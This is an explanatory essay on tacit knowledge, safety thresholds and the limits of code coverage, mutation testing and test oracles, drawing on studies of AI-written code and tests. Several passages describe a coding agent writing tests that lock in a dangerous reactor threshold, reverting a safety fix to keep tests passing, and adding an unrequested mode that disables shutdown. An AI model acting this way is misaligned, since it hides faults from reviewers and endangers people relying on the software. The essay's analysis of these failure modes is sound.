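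### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous when he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), gives a formula for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright at a given speed and angle. Cyclists follow the formula without knowing it, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

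The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the word "tacit" covered too many different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided it into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people haven't done so. They may be keeping a secret, or may wrongly assume that the listener already knows, or may not realise that it matters.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, like balancing on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it, and engineers may be able to build a machine that does the same thing, but people can't acquire the skill by reading the description.
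- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins's example is riding the bicycle in traffic, where a cyclist has to understand what other road users expect, which differs from country to country.

Relational knowledge is merely unwritten, not tacit in the strict sense, but it can still be hard to obtain. In a 1974 study, Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even these people did not always know which details of their design made it work.

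The classic statement for software is "Programming as Theory Building", a 1985 essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. Someone who has it can explain how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is, and can judge how best to change it. Naur described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. The team had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original programmers, but it repeatedly proposed changes that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw the problem with these changes at once.

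Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild such a theory from documents alone. That is a strong claim to base on a couple of cases from experience, and the new team did make working changes. But even if the claim is too strong, it is relevant to thresholds. A newcomer can use the table above to recalculate the threshold for a slower valve. If the plant switches to a sticky ingredient that coats the sensor and delays its readings, however, the table has no line for that delay. Someone who understands why the existing lines are there might think to account for it.

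### A setpoint, an oxygen alarm and a smell of oil

Most of the knowledge behind the reactor's threshold is relational in Collins's sense. Engineers can measure and write down the heating rate, the closing time and the sensor error. The 1 °C margin is a judgment, but they can give reasons for it too. However, the experience they use to decide which effects to include may be tacit.

The reasons behind a hospital alarm limit are more mixed. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in a patient's blood that is carrying oxygen. A ward might set the alarm to sound below 90%. The textbook explanation is that around this point, a small further fall in the pressure of oxygen in the blood makes the percentage drop steeply.

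But the right limit also depends on the patient. The British Thoracic Society recommends keeping oxygen saturation between 94% and 98% for most acutely ill patients, and between 88% and 92% for those at risk of retaining carbon dioxide, including some with chronic lung disease. Software with a fixed limit of 90% would sound an alarm for one of these at-risk patients at 89%, which is within their recommended range. A test of the 90% limit would still pass. The reason for a different limit was published years ago, but a programmer would have to know to look for it.

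The oximeter's error is less straightforward than the reactor sensor's. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in about 12% of the samples from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. A designer who used the same error figure for all patients would have underestimated the risk for some of them, and no one could tell this from the resulting number alone.

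Nurses also notice that a patient is getting worse before any alarm sounds, sometimes without being able to say what is wrong. Researchers have put some of this knowledge into words, although it seems tacit in the strict sense. In 2015 Gooske Douw and colleagues reviewed studies of nurses' worry about patients and found 37 signs and symptoms behind it, which they grouped into ten indicators, such as agitation and changes in breathing. Such a list may not capture everything an experienced nurse perceives.

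The plant operators in Shaw's story, who smelled and heard trouble on their rounds, come closest to Polanyi's idea. Even so, an operator may well be able to say that a whiff of oil near a certain pump means a leaking seal. How the operator recognises the smell is harder to describe, and control software has no input for it. Engineers can sometimes get round this by installing a gas detector or a microphone, so that nobody has to describe the smell or the sound. They can't do so if the operator only has a feeling that something is off and doesn't know what prompted it.

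### What leaves a trace

Shaw points out that a language model learns only from the world's "digital shadow". Two kinds of context leave only faint traces in this training data. Shaw calls context "implicit" if somebody could in principle infer it from other information, and "tacit" if it is undocumented and people are often not conscious of it.

Shaw illustrates this with an old puzzle about an object that casts a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above. The object could be a solid block or a folding paper cup like those people once used at water fountains, and the shadows don't show that the cup is hollow or has to hold water. The number 110 is like these shadows, since it could fit at least two quite different reactors.

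Some of Shaw's evidence comes from a 2026 conference on software architecture, where several research teams had used AI to work out the design of existing systems from their code. The teams mostly succeeded in recovering the modules and their connections, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led the designers to that structure.

The missing knowledge may lie outside the development team. Shaw retells a talk by Lewis Binns, whose software measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. Binns changed some data that the software collected for internal use, and users complained because they had come to depend on data they were never supposed to see. Fixing a bug could also make users' results wrong in the other direction if they had already compensated for it. The same could happen in a plant if someone corrected a sensor that read 3 °C too low while an operator was still adding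 three degrees by hand.

*An Abstraction Is Worth a Thousand Vibes* (Steghöfer and Borg, 2026) makes a related argument about vibe coding, in which people describe a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. Steghöfer and Borg start from a claim by Sean Grove of OpenAI that whoever writes the specification is now the programmer, and ask what gets lost. According to Shaw's summary, they answer that domain knowledge, design rationale and risk management will never be in the code, because they sit in layers of abstraction above it. AI tools that assume the code contains enough information will therefore produce complex systems that are hard to maintain.

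"Never" is too strong for a threshold, since a programmer can put the whole calculation for 110 °C into a comment, but it fairly describes what usually happens. Steghöfer and Borg also hold that only people can create meaningful abstractions of complex systems. This claim about ability doesn't follow from where the knowledge is stored.

Shaw's argument is strongest for facts about one plant. A model can't learn from public text that this reactor goes on heating for eight seconds. But the method for deriving a setpoint is public, in documents such as those of the IAEA and the NRC. A model that has learned the method could request the shutdown time, or refuse to choose a number without it. A coding agent can also read a company's internal documents while it works, so it isn't limited to its training data.

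### An agent at GKN Aerospace

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) shows what an agent can do with such documents and what it lacks when they are incomplete. In an experiment at the engines division of GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts in Sweden, the researchers asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to prepare load data for a strength analysis of a structure at the rear of an engine. The agent read the company's written procedure, inspected the data and wrote scripts, while the company's verified software did the engineering calculations.

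The new data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. It came in a different file format, it used imperial instead of metric units, it named certain points "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard", and the engine manufacturer had asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04. The new format and names would have made a conventional script stop or fail later. The units and the factor were more dangerous, because a script that ignored them would have produced wrong results without any error message.

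The researchers ran the agent ten times on this task, and it handled all four differences correctly every time. They checked the final loads against a reference result that a company expert had verified. A language model also assessed each script, and the expert agreed with all ten assessments. Two engineers also used the agent, one delegating the whole task and the other going step by step, and they got the same output.

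Ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time on this task, according to the formula that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use. Showing a rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and 99% would take 299. The test also covered only one scenario, and the lead author works for GKN. Still, the agent repeatedly detected two differences that would have caused silent errors, which is a good result for a model given an unfamiliar procedure.

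It could do this because the necessary information was written down. The factor of 1.04, for instance, was in the task description. During development and evaluation, the team found that the company's procedures left out steps that experienced engineers supplied from their own knowledge, and had to add them. The ten successes therefore most likely reflect the completed documents. The paper acknowledges that "the agent has nothing to read" where knowledge is mostly tacit and not in accessible documents.

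In the strict terminology, the missing steps that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call tacit were only unwritten, because the team was able to write them down. The attempt to automate the work revealed them. A newly hired engineer might have asked a colleague about the gaps, or filled them in without telling anyone.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out that every session with an agent also leaves a log of the engineer's intentions and reasons. *The Case for Vibe Modeling* (2026), however, warns that code can change over many rounds of conversation without an explicit record of assumptions, rationale or changed requirements. Both can be true, because if an engineer tells the agent to use 110 °C without giving a reason, even a complete log will contain only the number. If the engineer does give the reason, somebody still has to find it among thousands of lines of chat.

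### Tacit, or only unwritten?

The GKN case supports the broader objection that most of what people call tacit knowledge is just knowledge nobody has written down. Software researchers often use the term this way. Peng and Wang (2025), in *Code Digital Twin*, apply the term to design rationales and other knowledge that is "seldom documented yet essential". They propose to extract this knowledge from documents, discussions and the notes programmers attach to their changes, which would be impossible if nobody could put it into words.

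The objection is largely right about thresholds. Nuclear engineers derive setpoints from documented limits, error estimates and response times, and regulators expect to see the method. The fuel storage guidance shows the same kind of derivation in a few lines per tank. When a number protects people from a physical hazard, somebody can usually say what it depends on. Records of this kind could help make AI-written software safer, because an agent could use them as easily as a person could.

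But the nuclear industry took a long time to adopt this practice. An ISA subcommittee began work on setpoint drift in 1975, and the NRC reports that many older plants had set some of their limits without a consistent, formal analysis of how the instruments would perform. The industry also has a regulator that can demand the calculations. Most companies that write safety-relevant software have fewer specialists to do them, and not all have an inspector who will ask for them.

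A record also leaves out what its author doesn't realize readers need. Collins's laser builders could have described any detail of their apparatus if they had known which ones mattered. The supplier of the Buncefield switch knew what the padlock was for but didn't realize that others did not. Asking experts to write down everything they know about a reactor doesn't solve this, because they can't list it all. They need a specific question, such as "what happens between the trip and the moment the heating stops?", and the person or model asking it must already know a fair amount about reactors.

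## What code coverage measures and what it cannot see

Few teams have somebody who asks that kind of question about every threshold, but almost any team can measure code coverage, because common programming tools do it automatically. A result of 100% looks like a good reason to trust the tests, though how good a reason depends on what the percentage counts.

### Four measures applied to the shutdown function

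Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that run at least once during the tests. The shutdown function has one statement, so any test that calls it gives 100% coverage of that function.

Branch coverage measures how many of the possible outcomes at a program's branching points the tests exercise, as a share of the total. An "if" has two outcomes, so full branch coverage requires tests that take both paths. The shutdown function has no "if". It only evaluates a true-or-false expression, which engineers call a decision, and returns the result. Decision coverage, a close relative of branch coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false. The tests at 109 °C and 110 °C, with the trip not inhibited and the button not pressed, achieve this, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the inhibit switch and the button.

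Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation authorities expect for the most critical airborne software, is stricter. A decision consists of conditions, which are true-or-false parts that can't be split further. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, make every decision and condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

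The shutdown decision has the form (A and B) or C, and the function's four original tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Reading | A: at or above 110 °C | B: trip not inhibited | C: button pressed | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 °C | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | 110 °C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 110 °C | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | 20 °C | no | yes | yes | yes |

To show that a condition matters, an engineer looks for two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 2 do this for A, tests 2 and 3 for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. The readings in tests 1 and 4 are far apart, but A is false in both, so only C has changed.

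A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, which makes four for the shutdown function. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of the agency's software handbook, also gives four tests for a flight-abort command with the same logical form. Testing every combination of conditions would take 2ⁿ tests, or eight for the shutdown function, and soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. Hayhurst and colleagues report that airborne software has contained decisions with more than 36 conditions. With 36, there are about 69 billion combinations, which would take 22 years to test at 100 tests per second, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

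In mutation testing, developers call each altered copy of the program a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and the mutation score is

**killed mutants ÷ (killed mutants + surviving mutants)**

The count leaves out equivalent mutants, which no test can detect because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, if the sensor reports only whole degrees, "above 109" means the same as "at or above 110".

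Here are seven mutants of the shutdown function:

| Change | Killed by |
|---|---|
| "at or above" becomes "above" | test 2 |
| 110 becomes 109 | test 1 |
| 110 becomes 111 | test 2 |
| "and" becomes "or" | tests 1 and 3 |
| "or" becomes "and" | tests 2 and 4 |
| "not" disappears | tests 2 and 3 |
| "at or above" becomes "equal to" | none |

The four tests kill six of the seven mutants, a mutation score of 86%. The surviving mutant closes the valve at exactly 110 °C and leaves it open at 150 °C, yet it passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC. Even testing all eight combinations of conditions would miss it if every "hot" test used a reading of exactly 110 °C. NASA's handbook recommends testing just below a limit, at the limit and just above it. Adding a fifth test at 111 °C, just above the limit, kills the last mutant.

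### The same scores for a dangerous threshold

In the earlier example, the mistaken threshold of 120 °C came from the specification. Suppose instead that the specification is right, but a programmer types 120 instead of 110 and asks a coding agent to write the tests. The agent reads the function, works out what it does at 119, 120 and 121 °C, and uses those results as the expected values in the tests. It adds tests for the inhibit switch and the button as before.

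| | Threshold 110 °C | Threshold 120 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC | 100% | 100% |
| Mutants killed | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Highest temperature the vessel can reach | 129 °C | 139 °C |

Only the last row reveals the danger, since the vessel's limit is 130 °C.

None of the three coverage measures depends on the expected result. They record which statements ran and which values the conditions took, so a test that checks nothing adds as much coverage as a careful one. Mutation testing does depend on expected results, because a test without any would kill few mutants. But it treats the existing program as correct, so it also gives credit to tests that fail when the threshold is made safer. If an engineer corrects the threshold to 110 °C, the test at 119 °C fails because it asserts that the valve stays open. An agent instructed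 to keep all the tests passing might then undo the correction.

The five tests for the correct threshold would have exposed the typing error, since one of them expects the valve to close at 110 °C. They have the same structure and coverage as the agent's tests and differ only in where the expected results came from. Long before language models wrote tests, aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote warned of "a natural tendency" to treat the output of the actual code as the expected result when the code is the starting point for the tests.

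### Code that ought to exist

Coverage measures the share of a program's existing code that tests run, so it can't show that required code was never written. Google's *Understanding your coverage data* (2008) gives an example. A function can return success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program that calls it handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. One test for success and one for the fatal error bring coverage to 100%. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug but would not raise coverage, so a developer who looked only at coverage would think the test redundant.

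The shutdown function has a similar gap. A faulty sensor might return NaN, Python's value for "not a number". Checking whether NaN is at or above 110 gives false, so the function treats the reactor as cool and keeps the valve open. A safe version would need an extra line to handle such readings. The five tests don't reveal that this line is missing, and a mutation tool can't either, because it can only alter existing code.

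*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. The missing line of code could be any of these. The programmer may have overlooked a written rule about failed sensors, the designers may have had no plan for them, or nobody may have realised that the plant needed such a rule. If the rule is written down, a tester can derive a test from it. Otherwise somebody has to know that sensors fail in this way and think to ask about it.

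*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) examines two modules of an infusion pump created for medical device research. The modules existed in an early version with ten known faults and in a corrected version. In the early version, an infusion could begin with an empty drug reservoir. If someone stopped the pump during an extra dose requested by the patient, the patient could request another as soon as it restarted, because the waiting period never began. The software also failed to detect an alarm condition during the pump's first step. The researchers found that most of the ten faults were omissions, where the developers had forgotten a feature or the specification had left the outcome unclear. A nurse could have explained why patients must wait between doses, but a coverage report on the existing code would not have revealed that requirement.

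### Evidence from programs that people wrote

Coverage may still be a useful guide in practice, because tests that run more of a program might find more of its faults on average, even if they miss some kinds entirely.

In the best-known study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 smaller suites at random from the developers' tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The suites contained 3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests, with 1,000 suites of each size per program. For each suite, the researchers measured statement coverage, decision coverage and a measure similar to MC/DC, and counted the mutants it killed.

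When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of equal size, the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed was mostly low to moderate. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the suites in the same order. Without controlling for size, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, but a suite with more tests runs more code and also kills more mutants, so size alone could produce much of this. With size controlled, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times, and stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. The stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage.

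At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, which compared suites from many open-source projects and found that coverage did predict how many mutants a suite killed. Statement coverage was the best predictor. They argued that comparing suites across projects is closer to practice, because developers have one suite to judge and seldom choose among several for the same program. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubted that the analysis had separated the effect of coverage from that of size.

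Gay and colleagues used safety-critical software, which neither of those studies did. Their systems were the two pump modules, four modules of cockpit software from Rockwell Collins, and a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station. They used a tool to generate tests specifically to satisfy MC/DC, and compared these with random tests of the same total length. Each system had up to 250 mutants. The table gives the median share of mutants that the tests found when they checked only the system's outputs, as most tests do.

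| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, larger module | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, smaller module | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Tests built to satisfy one of the strictest coverage measures in regular use did worse than random tests on all four cockpit modules. They did much better than random tests on the docking and pump systems, because large parts of those programs become active only under specific conditions that random inputs rarely produce. But they still missed more than half of the mutants in those systems, which are copies of the program with small, deliberately introduced faults.

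For the larger display module, the generated tests achieved 100% MC/DC but found 18.6% of the mutants. When the researchers also compared every internal variable with its correct value, tests generated in the same way found 88.6%. Most of the mutants therefore changed an internal value without changing any output that the tests checked. The generated tests were short and left most inputs at their default values, so wrong values often didn't reach an output.

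Gay and colleagues also tried observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output. Tests generated for this measure beat random tests on all seven systems and found 90.5% of the mutants in the larger display module. A better coverage measure can fix part of the weakness, but it can't help with features that the developers forgot.

On the faulty version of the pump's dosing module, a median of 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. The researchers attribute this mostly to test length, because the real faults took time and particular combinations of events to appear. Two modules with ten faults are a small sample, but this is one of the few comparisons that used real faults in medical software.

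### When models write both the program and the tests

These studies used programs and faults from human developers. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) asked whether coverage and mutation testing work when language models write both the code and the tests.

The researchers used five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from four benchmarks of Python programming problems, each with a reference solution. Every model attempted every task ten times from the original description and ten times from a deliberately flawed one, which might be ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers ran the resulting 233,300 programs alongside the reference solutions, with extra tests they had generated to expose differences, and identified 73,785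 faulty programs.

Many of these faults were easy to expose. About 16% showed up on more than 99% of the tests, and half showed up on at least a third. The researchers discarded every fault that showed up on a quarter or more of the tests, which removed 43,272 and left 30,513. For each model and task, they then kept only the fault that was hardest to expose, which left 6,066.

Next, they had models write ordinary tests for the faulty programs. They built a suite by drawing from these tests at random, keeping each one that raised statement coverage, and stopping when the suite covered as much as all the tests together. They repeated this 100 times for each fault, and did the same for branch coverage and mutation score.

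Hamidi and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one:

**output of faulty program ≠ output of correct program**

It detects the fault if, in addition, the expected result written into the test disagrees with what the faulty program did:

**output of faulty program ≠ expected result**

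The agent's test at 119 °C triggers the fault but does not detect it. The correct shutdown function would close the valve at that reading, while the faulty one leaves it open. The test passes because its expected result is "valve stays open".

On average, test suites chosen for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the hard faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%. Each kind of suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The gap between triggering and detection was largest for programs by GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, the largest benchmark, where suites chosen for branch coverage triggered 81% of the faults and detected 0.7%. No criterion was consistently best, and choosing tests by coverage was often little better than choosing them at random.

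Keeping only the hardest fault per task lowers the rates by design, so the study doesn't show that tests miss 98% of the errors in AI-written code. The researchers describe most of the original faults as relatively trivial to catch, but their measure of difficulty counts only how many tests trigger a fault. A test still needs a correct expected result to catch an easy fault, and the study doesn't report how often the models' own tests had correct expected results. The models were also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were short Python exercises, which are very different from reactor software.

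The selection is less likely to explain the gap between triggering and detecting faults, because it affected both rates. The tests triggered about a third of these faults but nearly always accepted the wrong answer, probably because the models had seen the faulty code and treated its behaviour as intended. To check this, the researchers hid the code and asked models to supply expected results from the task description alone, for inputs known to trigger a fault. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%.

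For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, fault detection did not change. Hamidi and colleagues say they expected this, because changing the expected results does not change the test inputs. That explains why coverage would stay the same, but not why detection would, so this part of the experiment needs to be rechecked. Even in the best case, more than 70% of the faults went undetected, although the original task descriptions were available in writing. A model judging a threshold whose rationale nobody recorded would have less information to work with.

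### What the numbers are good for

The strongest argument for coverage is that a low figure is informative even if a high one is not, because no test can find a fault in code it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes doubt coverage as a target but recommend it for finding the parts of a program that need more tests.

Coverage can also reveal code that no requirement calls for. Suppose an agent adds such code to the reactor software, in the form of a maintenance mode that switches off the automatic shutdown. Tests derived from the requirements will never run that mode, so a coverage report will show its lines as not run, and somebody can ask why they exist. Hayhurst and colleagues give this as a main purpose of measuring coverage in aviation, where tests must come from the requirements and coverage is used afterwards to check them. If the agent writes its tests from the code, they will probably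 run the maintenance mode too, so the coverage report won't flag it.

Experiments by Gay and colleagues support this order of work. When they removed tests from a large random set without reducing its coverage, the remaining tests found up to 13% more mutants than random sets of the same size. The improvement was mostly limited to the cockpit modules, where random tests could reach nearly all of the code.

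Mutation testing has a better record than coverage. In human-written code, tests that kill more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this link in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on agent-produced software, still treats mutation analysis as a stronger criterion than coverage because of this link. However, Hamidi and colleagues found hardly any advantage over coverage, and suggest that language models make different kinds of mistakes from people. They had removed the faults that many tests would trigger, which may partly explain why they found so little advantage.

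*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) helps explain why the evidence conflicts. The study used 11 language models to write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. Each model wrote one set of tests from the corrected code and another from the buggy code.

With the corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores also tended to find more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. This fits a common use of tests, protecting working code against later mistakes. However, the correlations compare only 13 model settings, and they were weak among test suites from a single model. With the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests would find the bug, however the researchers made the comparison.

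They could not calculate a useful mutation score for the buggy code, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the existing program before the tool changes it, and a test that exposes a bug fails. In the reactor example, a developer with the 120 °C function and a test that expects the valve to close at 110 °C would have to correct the function or delete the test before the tool could produce a score.

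## Where a test's expected result comes from

In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, many tests ran faulty code but still passed because their expected results were wrong too. Running more of the program can't correct a wrong expected result. A test's expected result may come from a careful calculation, a model's guess or the code under test itself.

### The oracle problem

Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist at New York University, described the difficulty in "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" in 1982. She called a program non-testable if testers have no oracle for it, or if working out the right output is too hard to be practical. Some programs are written to find an answer nobody knows, and others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also considered testers who misunderstand what the program should do. Their oracle fits a different specification from the one the users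 need. The programmers of the English batch reactor would have had this problem as testers, because they took "controlled variables" to mean the valve settings.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat an oracle D as a rule that accepts or rejects what a program did, and that may have no verdict in some cases. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. Nobody can know G except in trivial cases, but it helps to define two virtues of a real oracle. For any behaviour *a*:

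- D is sound if **D(a) ⇒ G(a)**, so that whatever the test accepts is right.
- D is complete if **G(a) ⇒ D(a)**, so that the test accepts whatever is right.

The tests an agent wrote by reading the faulty shutdown function are unsound, because they accept an open valve at 115 °C. A test that required a closed valve at 105 °C would make the oracle incomplete, because it would reject the correct program, an error testers call a false alarm.

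If neither a specification nor an earlier version of the program can serve as the oracle, the last resort is a person who knows the field's norms and facts. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012, of which only 56 dealt with what to do when there is no automated oracle.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications that had appeared by July 2026. It divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the code, and an oracle, which specifies the expected result. Tools can check whether a generated test compiles and runs, and can return any errors to the model for repair, but determining whether the expected result is correct remains an open challenge.

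### What each source can reveal

The table ranks six sources of expected results by what they could reveal about the shutdown software.

| Source | A mistake it can reveal | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and error messages | The function stops with an error when a sensor sends text instead of a number | Any wrong answer that looks normal |
| The code's present behaviour | A later edit changes the threshold by accident | Anything that is already wrong |
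| A model's guess from a short request | The operator's button does nothing | A wrong threshold, if the request doesn't give the right one |
| A written specification | The programmer typed 120 instead of 110 | The specification itself has 120 |
| An independent reference, such as a second team's calculation | The specification has 120 | A false fact on which both teams relied |
| Measurement on the real reactor | Heating goes on for 10 seconds after the trip instead of 8 | Conditions that nobody tried |

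The ranking is rough because a source lower in the table is better only if somebody uses it well. For instance, an independent reference may be less independent than it looks. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

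Automated tools tend to use the sources near the top of the table because those sources take little effort to use. A tool can detect a crash or record the code's current behaviour without any information about reactors. Measurement requires a plant, instruments and somebody who knows what to measure.

### Tests that protect a fault

Developers use the code's current behaviour as an oracle in regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. If the code was already wrong, its wrong result becomes the expected result, as happened in the agent's test at 119 °C.

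Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers had accepted into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They treated the resulting code as correct and made 60,780 faulty versions by introducing small artificial errors. They kept a faulty version only if the project's own tests missed the error and a language model that saw both the correct and faulty versions could write a test to expose it.

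That left about 17,500 faults. For each one, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and had to write a test for the changed lines. It did not receive the correct version. It could revise the test for up to six turns, until the test ran those lines and passed on the faulty code.

In one SciPy example, the researchers inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so that calling the function in the default way caused an error. The model read this code and wrote a test that passes only if the error occurs, so the test will fail when somebody fixes the fault.

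Charoosaei and colleagues call such a test fault-enforcing. They ran every test on both versions of the code and sorted the tests by the outcome:

| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
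| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. This is partly due to a rule the researchers copied from existing tools, which accept a test only if it passes on the current code. Every test accepted under this rule is either weak or fault-enforcing. The fault-revealing tests in the table are tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

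A tool could instead show these failing tests to a developer, as the researchers suggest, but the developer would have to check several tests for each one that revealed a fault. On the study's figures, only about one failing test in seven to nine did so, and the others were invalid.

Most fault-enforcing tests also last as the project changes. The researchers reinserted each fault into later versions of the project, over up to 49 further pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of these tests still enforced their fault. Most of the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The generated tests came to detect the fault in only seven of 2,480 cases. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

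The faults were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have identified a function's failing default call as a fault. It would have been much less likely to identify the reactor's mistaken threshold.

### Writing the code first

Older test generators that use no language model have the same weakness, because they record whatever the program does. A model could in principle do better, since it can read a description of what the program is for. But the study of pull requests cites 2024 work by Michael Konstantinou, Renzo Degiovanni and Mike Papadakis, who found that the expected results in models' tests tend to follow what the code does rather than what it should do.

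*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined how the order of coding and testing affects fault detection. It used the same five models as Hamidi and colleagues, on short Python exercises, and again selected faults that were hard to expose. In one set-up, a model wrote tests from the task description in a fresh session. In the other, the conversation already contained the description and a faulty solution, as it would if a developer had asked for code first and tests afterwards. Tests written in fresh sessions detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty solution.

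Models that saw both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone, and about 13 points fewer than models that saw the description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question and correct their own tests, made little difference. Coverage did not reveal the missed faults, since for each model the average share of lines that the tests ran differed by less than two percentage points between the fresh sessions and the conversations.

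The tests based on the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more of them. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the advantage comes from better expected results, which they did not measure directly.

This suggests an easy improvement, which is to have a model write the tests in a separate session before any code exists, much as Bouchery does. When the researchers made the descriptions vague or incomplete, tests based on them still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests based on the full description and the code together. But they tried this only on introductory exercises, where a model can usually guess what a vague description leaves out, whereas it can't guess a value like a reactor's heating rate.

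### Inputs that the code doesn't suggest

An oracle can only check results for inputs that are tested. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which inputs models choose. It introduces an evaluation called BlindSpotEval and applies it to 14,320 tests. Four models, each using four prompting methods, wrote the tests for 895 complex Java functions from public code. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B.

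For every function, the researchers listed inputs that a careful tester would try. A true-or-false input should take both values. A number should be zero in one test and negative in another. Text and lists should be empty at least once, and an object should be null, Java's value for no object, at least once. If the code compares an input with a limit, as in `x < 5`, the tests should use values below, at and above the limit.

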